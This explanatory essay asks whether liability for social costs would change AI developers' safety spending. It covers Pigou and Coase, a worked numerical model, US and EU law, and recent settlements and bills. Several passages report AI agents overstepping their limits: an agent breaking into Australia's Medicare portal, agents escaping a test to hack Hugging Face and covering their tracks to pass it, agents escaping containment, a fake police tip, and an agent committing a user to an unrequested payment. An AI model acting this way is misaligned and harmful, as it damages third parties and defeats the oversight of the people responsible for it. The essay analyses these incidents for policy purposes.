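# Would AI developers' incentives change if they were liable for the social costs of deployment?

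## What would it mean for a developer to bear the social costs of AI?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused to others. Debates about AI liability mostly concern developers, which train and supply AI models, and deployers, which build those models into products or use them in their own work. Some of the harm AI systems cause is what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that caused it. Internalising an externality means making whoever causes the cost face it when deciding what to do. Supporters of AI liability expect developers that face these costs to spend more on safety. How much more depends on what fraction of the harm they expect to pay for and how much harm each dollar of safety spending prevents.

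### An agent in a stranger's computer

In June 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had an AI agent research medical spending. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer by itself. This one was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

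Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, heard nothing for twelve weeks. OpenAI then emailed the agency's inbox for public tips, where nobody noticed the message for about a day and a half. The agency's security staff checked the flaw, worked overnight on the analysis and hardened the system, and the federal government set up a taskforce and a review. Public servants did all of this work, though their agency had not hired the agent and had no say in how OpenAI tested it.

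Australia's deputy prime minister called the incident "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). By early October, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing data on its agents' attacks, as reported in The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026), but none of that money went towards the agency's repair bill. A developer's incentives depend on s, the fraction of a harm that it expects to pay for itself. At s = 1 it expects to pay for all of the harm, and at s = 0 it expects to pay for none.

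About a century ago, in *The Economics of Welfare*, the economist Arthur Pigou described how one person, while doing a paid service for another, can incidentally harm third parties for whom nobody can enforce compensation. His examples include a landowner whose game preserve sends rabbits onto the neighbour's land, and an alcohol trade that increases public spending on police and prisons. Rewriting the contract between buyer and seller does not help, because the injured people have no part in it. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. Users who suffer harm can take their business elsewhere or demand compensation, but strangers have no such leverage, so he expects developers to underinvest in the precautions that protect them.

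The strangers might instead bargain with the developer. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would strike a bargain, and the law's choice of who pays would not change what anyone produces. In one of Coase's examples, a cattle-raiser's third steer would destroy $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he must pay $3 in damages if he keeps the steer. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, and he loses that money if he keeps it. Keeping the steer costs him $3 in both cases, so he makes the same choice.

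Real bargains have costs, because the parties have to find each other, agree on terms and check that both sides keep to them. Coase thought these costs could be high when many people suffer the nuisance, as with factory smoke. With an AI agent, the first difficulty is finding the other party. Services Australia could not have negotiated with OpenAI before the break-in, because nobody at either organisation knew that the agent would go there, which it did only after failing somewhere else. OpenAI has since notified "dozens of third parties" about adverse activity by its models, and none of them could have known beforehand that they had something to negotiate about.

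So the legal rule does matter when the harm falls on strangers. But Coase would not have concluded that the developer should always pay. He argued that every arrangement costs something to run and that doing nothing is sometimes cheapest. He also saw harm as reciprocal, because restraining A to protect B harms A. The Medicare portal had a flaw that let an outsider run instructions on the server without a password, and fixing the flaw may have been cheaper than restraining every agent that might find it.

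### Care, activity and the moment of payment

A developer can reduce the harm it does by being more careful or by doing less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, 2025) uses driving to explain the difference between care and activity. Activity is how many miles a person drives, and care is how cautiously they drive each mile. For an AI developer, care includes testing a model, monitoring it and restricting what it can reach. Some of this care is very basic. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. Activity is how many agents the company runs, on how many tasks, and whether it releases a model at all.

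The two main liability rules would affect these choices differently. Under negligence, a defendant pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives storing explosives in populated areas as an example of an activity to which American courts apply strict liability. It also describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells a model to make money and the model does so by hacking into bank accounts. Under negligence, the account holders would have to show that the developer had failed to take some reasonable precaution, but under strict liability they would only have to show that its system caused the loss.

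Negligence liability mostly does not limit how much of an activity people do. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, Weil observes, the court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether AI companies used established safety techniques, without considering whether they should have built the system at all. A careful developer could then double the number of agents it runs without increasing the damages it expects to pay. Under strict liability, each additional agent would increase them.

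A developer can pay before any harm happens, through a tax, an insurance premium or a levy, or afterwards, through damages. Paying beforehand requires an estimate of the risk, and people disagree enormously about the risks of AI. Weil counts this in favour of damages, which a court sets after seeing the actual injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues stress that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that a court cannot collect more than the company has. Payment beforehand rewards care only if the sum falls as the developer becomes safer. A flat fee may discourage a company from entering the business, but once the company has paid, the fee gives it no further reason to be careful.

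Four instruments put these ideas into practice.

- Under strict liability, the developer compensates the people its system harms, whether or not it took care. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar at Yale, supplied much of the reasoning in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), where he argued that accident law should minimise the sum of what accidents cost and what it costs to avoid them.
- Compulsory insurance is a legal duty to hold cover, up to a stated sum, for harm done to others. The developer pays a premium beforehand and the insurer pays the victims afterwards, so the effect on safety depends on how closely the insurer watches and prices the developer's conduct.
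- A no-fault compensation fund is a pool, usually fed by a levy, that pays victims without proof of fault. It spares victims a lawsuit over who was careless, though a developer's incentive to take care then depends on how the levy works.
- A Pigouvian tax is a tax equal to the harm that an activity does to others. Pigou's own examples include the British petrol duty and motor licence tax, which he called an incomplete use of the principle, since motorists wore out the roads and the proceeds went to the roads.

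### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might cause one large accident. It spends x on safety, in millions of dollars. The chance of the accident is

p(x) = 0.10 · e^(−x/50)

The chance of harm is 10% with no safety spending, and it halves with roughly every $35 million spent. The harm, H, is $10 billion, or 10,000 when measured in millions of dollars. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any real system.

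The developer expects to pay a share s of the harm, so it chooses x to make its own expected cost as small as possible:

x + s · p(x) · H = x + 1,000 · s · e^(−x/50)

Each additional million of safety spending costs the developer one million. It also lowers the expected bill for harm, by 20 · s · e^(−x/50) million (the slope of the second term). The developer keeps spending until the saving has shrunk to the cost:

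20 · s · e^(−x/50) = 1, and therefore x = 50 · ln(20s)

Substituting this into the accident formula gives a probability of 0.005/s. If s is 0.05 or less, even the first million spent saves the developer at most a million, so the developer spends nothing.

| Share paid (s) | Safety spending | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 million | 0.5% | $50 million | $200 million |
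| 0.5 | $115 million | 1% | $100 million | $215 million |
| 0.1 | $35 million | 5% | $500 million | $535 million |
| 0.05 or less | $0 | 10% | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The last column is Calabresi's sum, the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. It is lowest at s = 1 because a developer that pays for all the harm minimises that sum. Economists have proved this result more generally for strict liability under ideal conditions. Some risk remains even at s = 1 because, beyond $150 million, another $1 million of safety spending would prevent less than $1 million of expected harm.

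Society's losses rise unevenly as the developer's share of the harm falls. Cutting the share from 100% to 50% costs society only about $15 million, while cutting it from 50% to 10% costs another $320 million. Raising the share from 5% to 50% would therefore achieve about 98% of the possible gain, so developers don't need to pay for all of the harm. But raising it from 1% to 4% quadruples what the developer expects to pay and leaves its safety spending at zero.

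The share s can easily be low. If one victim in five sues successfully and recovers half their losses, s is 0.1. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim may never learn that a criminal used AI to steal their bank login. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, which is a serious limit for some developers if the harm is $10 billion.

Liability also affects whether the developer releases the model. With the same numbers, suppose the release would earn $100 million before safety spending and damages. At s = 0.05, the developer expects these costs to total $50 million, so it releases the model, and the rest of the world faces an expected loss of $950 million. At s = 1, it expects them to total $200 million, so it holds the model back.

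### What the example leaves out

A company can lose customers after an accident even if no court holds it liable. Lexie White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI tightened its security protocols after the Medicare break-in as it tried to win back the confidence of Australian officials and consumers. In the example, a developer that expects an accident to cost it $1 billion in lost business will spend $35 million on safety with no liability at all, just as it would at s = 0.1. It is hard to estimate how much business a developer would lose, particularly when the victims are strangers and the customers are happy with the product.

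The formula also assumes the developer is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a guaranteed loss of $50 million the same as a 0.5% chance of losing $10 billion. Trout considers this a fair description of most firms. Managers who fear for the company's survival would spend more than the table shows.

Safety spending probably falls when several firms compete. Trout's list of distortions in the AI industry includes a race for market share and rivals benefiting from safety research they did not fund. If each million dollars spent on testing also costs the developer a million in sales to a faster competitor, then full liability alone (s = 1) would lead it to spend $115 million, less than the $150 million that would be best for society.

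Finally, a developer does not capture all the good that its models do. Pigou thought the gains from inventions passed quickly to the public through lower prices, and he proposed a bounty, the reverse of his tax, for benefits of this kind. A developer that pays for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit may hold back a model that would have done more good than harm. Weil thinks this worry is overstated, because the rewards of AI would still attract heavy investment after developers had paid for the risks. That forecast could be wrong for a model with large public benefits and thin profits. In the example, an uncaptured benefit affects only whether the developer should release the model. If it does, the best safety budget is still $150 million, unless the safety measures make the model less useful.

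## What do AI developers already pay when their systems cause harm?

As of December 2026, what an AI developer pays for a harm depends largely on who suffered it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Families whose child died after long conversations with a chatbot have first had to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product. The organisations whose computers AI agents broke into in 2026 seem to have recovered little or nothing. The share of the harm that developers pay for, s, ranges from substantial to roughly zero and tends to be lowest when the victims are strangers to the developer.

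### Negligence and product liability in the United States

No federal statute makes developers compensate third parties for harm their models cause, so victims mostly sue under state tort law, the largely judge-made rules on compensation for wrongs. Someone suing for negligence has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. It is often hard to trace a loss to one developer or to show what reasonable care would have been. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents define how careful a company must be when it builds an AI tool.

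American courts also generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury or property damage. A family can sue if an agent shuts down a hospital's systems and a patient dies, but a company has a much weaker claim if an agent gets into its network and it spends a month checking what the agent touched. Many of the harms from AI agents so far resemble the company's loss.

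Victims can also sue under product liability law, which makes a manufacturer liable for injuries caused by flaws in how it made or designed a product, or by its failure to warn of a danger. For design defects, though, many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which brings the test close to negligence. In those states, a developer can escape liability if nobody knew a safer way to build the model.

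The victim must also show that the software is a product, a category that courts traditionally reserved for physical goods. The leading case, *Garcia v. Character.AI*, involves a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court let the product liability claim proceed because the minor's mother objected to the app's design, not to the ideas it expressed. The court ruled only on whether the case could continue, so its decision does not bind other courts or establish that the design was defective.

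A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Victims still have to prove the other elements of their claims.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims sue and prosecutors bring charges. But it requires proof of intent, and intent is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting by itself, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. OpenAI did not intend its agent to enter the Australian Medicare portal. The agent may have done so deliberately, but nobody can sue it because it is not a person.

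### Who pays under the contract

Developers usually sell access to their models under standard terms. OpenAI's business terms from November 2023 show a common pattern. They capped OpenAI's liability to a customer at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months, and they required the customer to cover claims that third parties brought over the customer's application. OpenAI in turn promised to defend customers against copyright claims, a risk that worried customers and that they could do little to control.

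Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year for a model, builds an agent with it, and loses $5 million when the agent deletes its records. Under a cap like that, the company could recover at most $200,000, or 4% of the loss. In the previous section's example, a developer that expected to pay 4% spent nothing on safety.

The cap does not bind people who never signed the contract. They can still sue the developer, which can then demand reimbursement from its customer. How much this protects the developer depends on how much the customer can pay. A five-person start-up's promise of reimbursement is worth very little compared with a bank's, especially now that some insurers exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies.

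The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, argues that these contracts leave the costs with small firms that cannot test or repair the underlying model. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void any business contract that shifts a frontier developer's liability to someone else. The institute is right that a deployer cannot retrain the model, but the deployer often decides which files, accounts and websites an agent can reach, and may be able to prevent a particular accident at the lowest cost. Voiding every such contract would weaken the deployer's incentive to prevent those accidents. The institute's bill partly addresses this by allowing courts to divide responsibility according to what each company contributed.

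Deployers have paid for some errors. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount later. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* uses the case to introduce the state bills on AI liability.

### Europe's new product rules

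The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A model released earlier stays under the 1985 rules unless a later change substantially modifies it.

Under the new directive, a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a company builds another developer's model into its product, both can be liable, and neither can exclude its liability to the victim by contract. The directive also no longer lets member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for a series of identical injuries. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

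This regime is stronger than those of most American states, but it compensates only individuals. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Businesses and public agencies cannot claim for their own losses. If the Medicare break-in had happened in France in 2027, the agency running the portal could not have used the directive to recover the cost of its staff's overnight work.

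A developer can also defend itself by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The defence could matter a good deal for AI, because developers often learn how a model behaves only after release.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based lawsuits. These lawsuits cover some losses that product liability does not. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Victims whose losses the product directive doesn't cover therefore depend on each country's own law, under which claims can still be hard to prove. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI-generated search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports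 that the judges rejected Google's argument that users could check the summaries themselves. Google both developed and deployed the system, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between two companies.

### What developers have paid so far

Anthropic's settlement over pirated books is far larger than any known payment for an AI system's behaviour. A federal judge found in June 2025 that training on books could be fair use (lawful copying without permission), but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled a few months later. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026).

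The settlement covered roughly 480,000 works, at about $3,000 each. American copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 per work without proof of what the owner lost, with the top of that range reserved for wilful infringement, so Anthropic faced possible damages of $360 million to $72 billion. The victims were also easy to identify, because the files had titles and the copyright register listed their owners. Most harm from AI agents carries no such preset damages, and its victims are harder to identify. Anthropic's own employees decided to download the books, so the settlement gives developers a reason to buy their training data legally but no reason to test how a model behaves.

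The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide bear more directly on model safety. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after the death of her fourteen-year-old son. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others without disclosing the terms. As a result, no appeals court has decided in Garcia's case whether a chatbot is a product.

In August 2025, the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, and seven more suits against the company followed that November. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that Adam had broken its terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. If courts accept that defence, a developer could reduce s for harm to users by writing stricter terms. The defence would not work against a stranger who never agreed to any terms. According to Stanciuc, such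 lawsuits were still testing the law in October 2026.

These cases have probably influenced spending even without a verdict. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Both companies were also facing bad publicity and pressure from regulators and politicians, so these changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

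The agent incidents of 2026 have led to more political anger than compensation. In the Medicare case, public servants repaired the damage at public expense. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. About 1,200 agents took part, tried to steal data and covered their tracks, according to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) explains that they did it to pass the test. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the break-in the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" but did not mention any payment to Hugging Face.

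Other targets included the US Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Each incident probably cost the recipient little more than some staff time. Few organisations would hire lawyers to recover so little, particularly when the law is uncertain, so the developer can expect to pay almost none of it. Many such incidents could add up to a large social cost without leading to any lawsuits.

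### The argument in Washington

The Trump administration has chosen liability over new safety rules. Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that AI would be safest if companies were "liable for what they build and generate", and that lawmakers should not grant them any exemption. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks also prefers existing liability law to new regulation.

This position depends on existing law being strong enough. Gabriel Weil, whose case for AI liability the previous section described, thinks it isn't. He told Bloomberg that an agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, and that "no one could be liable under current law". In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), he calls for three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown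 University, is more hopeful about the courts. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices are both flexible enough to reach AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Yet he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of its ban on unfair and deceptive practices, so the ban would put limited pressure on a developer with no previous violations.

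Weil and Ohm disagree about how far judges will extend existing rules, and nobody will know until a case reaches judgment, so developers setting safety budgets today have to guess. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that courts will make it pay for the full harm and an 80% chance that it will pay nothing, its expected share of the cost is 20%. Under the assumptions of the worked example, that would lead it to spend about $69 million on safety, less than half of the ideal $150 million. Bessent's threat may therefore have some effect even if the law turns out to be weak.

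Several proposals would change the law itself.

| Proposal | When the developer would pay | Would a careful developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senators Durbin and Hawley, 2025) | Its product was defective, lacked a proper warning or broke an express promise | Only if the product was defective or broke a promise |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senators Hawley and Murphy, 2026) | It knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | No |
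| CLAIM Act (Representative Trahan, draft, 2026) | Its agent caused the harm | Yes |
| Trump America AI Act (Senator Blackburn, draft, 2026) | It breached a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm | Not under that duty |
| Senator Lummis's bill (2025) | It did not qualify for immunity when licensed professionals used its product | No, if it qualified |

The AI LEAD Act would establish nationwide that AI systems are products. Most of its grounds for liability already apply to manufacturers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing a developer. The bill, now before the U.S. Congress, defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI product, so a deployer that heavily retrained a model would take on a developer's liability. The bill borrows from a model law written by the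 American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with many business members, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

Hawley's newer bill, written with the Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to impose civil and criminal liability, and would let both state attorneys general and the federal one prosecute. Hawley said it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. As 葉 reports it, the developer's test is easier to meet than recklessness, because it covers a company that merely should have known what its agent could do. An operator would be liable only if they knew the agent would recklessly cause damage.

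Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. That would add pressure that damages do not, since a company cannot serve an executive's sentence or insure against it. The bill covers only hacking, however. It would apply to an incident like the Hugging Face one if it happened in the United States after the bill became law, but not to a chatbot's bad advice or to a model that helped someone make a weapon.

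The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, a proposal from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would hold developers responsible for harm by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Of the five proposals in the table, it comes closest to pure strict liability. Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 7 October.

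Cynthia Lummis's bill would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, provided that the developers publish a model card (a summary of how the model works and performs) and key design specifications, PYMNTS reports. Whether this trade of secrecy for less liability is a good one depends on whether a doctor who has read the specifications can catch the errors that the developer would no longer pay for.

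Some bills use fines rather than damages. A House draft from June 2026 would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, and would impose civil penalties on those that failed to comply (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). A developer that followed these rules but still caused an accident would owe the victims nothing under the draft's penalties.

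The administration's account of what the laboratories want is only partly accurate. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield". The previous week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the leading laboratories to slow down together. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could hold certain conversations about safety. *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) reports that Bessent saw this as a slippery slope towards companies writing their own rules. That is a reasonable worry about competition, but the waiver would not have changed what Anthropic owed anyone its models harmed.

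OpenAI did support a liability exemption in an Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which developers would not be liable for "critical harms" such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Such an exemption would cut s for the largest accidents, for which a developer already expects to pay only part of the cost. OpenAI's position on antitrust was more modest than Amodei's. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not think it needed an antitrust waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google.

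### Customers, staff and promises

Even without any law, customers put some pressure on developers to prevent harm. They do not want an assistant that deletes their files, and businesses pay for reliability. But a company that uses an agent for market research has little reason to switch suppliers if the same model broke into someone else's server during a test, unless it fears a break-in on its own servers.

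Concern for reputation can also lead developers to spend money. At its early October rate, OpenAI's review of its agents' attacks would cost over $180 million a year, and no court had ordered it. This is the clearest recent sign that pressure short of a court judgment can make a developer spend, but it is hard to say which pressure did so. By then OpenAI also faced an Australian government review, a Senate hearing and the threat of criminal liability. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, warned that it would not tolerate slow notification or a failure to take responsibility. The review examines past attacks, so it prevents future harm only if OpenAI acts on what it learns.

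Staff have a different kind of leverage, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and can easily find work at a rival. Some use it publicly. Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, accused the companies in September of "gambling with our lives". But an earlier case at OpenAI suggests that staff pressure has limits. In 2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of highly capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received it. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team and both of its leaders had resigned, one complaining publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety.

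The most prominent voluntary promise is now the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI executives signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories accepted responsibility for developing their technology safely and committed to "layers of controls and audits". President Trump called it "morally binding", which presumably means nobody can sue to enforce it. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to meet the administration's 31 December deadline for setting up internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, had already questioned whether commitments like these would be more than "empty declarations".

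An earlier set of White House commitments, from 2023, gives some idea of what to expect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their promises. The average score was slightly above 50%. For protecting model weights, the files that thieves would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some companies may have done the work without disclosing it, for understandable security reasons, so the scores probably understate what companies did. The scores also don't measure spending. Developers do not publish safety budgets that could be compared from year to year, so outsiders can't tell whether the 2023 promises raised spending or described what the companies were going to do anyway.

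## Which harms from AI can be traced to a developer?

A developer pays for a harm only if somebody can trace the harm to its model and show that the law covers it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) contrasts AI with climate change. Economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but nobody can match a particular flood to a particular power station, so Weil favours taxing emissions. He expects harms from AI to be more concentrated and easier to trace, which favours liability. This holds for some AI harms but plainly not for others. The table lists harms roughly in order of how hard they are to trace to one developer, starting with the easiest.

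| Harm | Can the victim name the developer? | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's break-in | Usually, if the developer discloses it | The loss is often purely financial |
| Bad advice to a user | Yes, from the account history | Proving that the advice changed what happened |
| Misuse by a criminal | Sometimes, but rarely if the criminal downloaded the model | The criminal's own choice |
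| Fraud and misinformation at scale | Rarely | Unknown source, and often no injury that courts recognise |
| Strain on local power and water | Only as one company among many | Mixed causes, and prices that regulators approve |
| Lost jobs | Sometimes | The law lets competitors take each other's business |

### What a claimant must prove

A negligence claim first requires a duty of care. American courts generally expect people to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but they make exceptions. Car dealers, for example, need not check that their customers have driving licences. Some people in the AI industry think developers should owe no duty when others misuse their models. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls that position indefensible, though he accepts that courts may need to limit the duty.

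The claimant must then prove factual cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the claimant must show both that the model did the damage and that the test would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. Weil thinks this may be hard to prove because AI models are so opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that judges relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman became fatally ill after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Guido Calabresi, by then a judge, ruled that when an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. This would help victims of reckless developers more than victims of fairly careful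 ones.

The harm must also be foreseeable, and whether it is depends on how broadly a court describes it. Probably nobody at OpenAI foresaw that an agent researching medical spending would enter Australia's Medicare portal. But it is easy to foresee that an agent with internet access might break into something. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, favours the broad description, because under the narrow one developers could escape liability by pointing to their models' unpredictability. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts this argument but points out that it does not settle how to divide the blame among a developer, a deployer and a user.

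If a criminal caused the harm, the developer can argue that the crime, not its own carelessness, was responsible. This defence tends to fail when the defendant should have guarded against that kind of crime. After a man in Florida died in the 2001 anthrax attacks, the state's supreme court ruled that laboratories holding anthrax had a duty to protect others from its theft and misuse. A developer that let thieves copy a dangerous model could face a similar claim.

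Finally, negligence law generally bars claims for purely financial loss. In 2015 a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of households out of their homes, and local businesses lost customers. California's supreme court rejected the businesses' negligence claims in 2019, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit such claims once it allowed any. A cyberattack that closed a port for a week would raise the same problem, since everyone who trades through the port would lose money.

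### Agents, advice and criminals

Break-ins by agents are the easiest harms to trace, because the developer often has a record of what its agent did. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its experimental agents had escaped containment more than 80 times and launched unauthorised cyberattacks (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). Private victims would find it harder to win in court. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes, so it does not cover a model that a developer uses internally. Victims would need to sue for negligence instead, and many would fail because they lost only staff time and money.

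Agents also cause trouble for their users. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The messages would show exactly when the agent went beyond his request. He or the organisers could then argue that the agent should have asked for confirmation before committing him to a large payment.

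When a chatbot gives bad advice, the account history identifies the model and preserves its words, so the dispute is over whether the advice caused the harm. In the Raine case, OpenAI alleges that Adam Raine was mentally ill before the conversations, and a jury would have to decide whether he would have died anyway. The causal chain is longer when another company builds the product on the developer's model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a hypothetical company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. A patient who receives dangerous advice can probably sue the local company, but the American developer's liability is unsettled.

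When someone uses a model to commit a crime, that person also shares the responsibility. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Action News Jax reports that the complaint refers to two separate shootings. Any claim over such a shooting has to account for the gunman's own decision to fire. Courts will probably distinguish between teaching a general skill and helping with a specific crime. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack into a crypto wallet, and he doubts that any court would hold the developer liable for that alone. A court would be more likely to hold the developer liable if the model had planned the theft step by step.

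Criminals rarely have enough money to pay their victims, so it matters how a state divides damages among several wrongdoers. Under one rule, a defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, but the victim can collect the full damages from a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, gives the example of a $100,000 injury caused by an AI deployer and a user. The deployer owes $30,000 if it has 30% of the fault, but can owe the full $100,000 if it has 60%. If the same rule applied to a developer and a penniless criminal, raising the developer's share of the fault from 50% to 51% would double what it owes.

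### Harms with thousands of sources

In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice in messages to foreign ministers and American politicians. The recipients knew they had been targeted, but not who had done it or which model had produced the voice. Victims of AI-assisted fraud often lack the same information, so they have nobody to sue even though courts recognise their loss.

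Misinformation is harder still, because often nobody has suffered a loss that a court would compensate. Weil puts political disinformation outside the reach of tort law altogether. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) include in the harm the time and money people spend checking what they read. The total could be large, but each person's share is tiny and impossible to link to a particular model.

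The companies that add to electricity demand are easy to identify, but each one's effect on bills is hard to measure. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. To trace that increase to one developer, a household would have to separate the effect of AI from that of other computing, one data centre from another, and all of them from the other causes of rising prices. Regulators had also approved the rates, and American courts generally refuse to award damages that would in effect change approved rates. Ohio's regulator has required large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This moves some of the cost onto the companies without anyone having to prove which company caused which increase.

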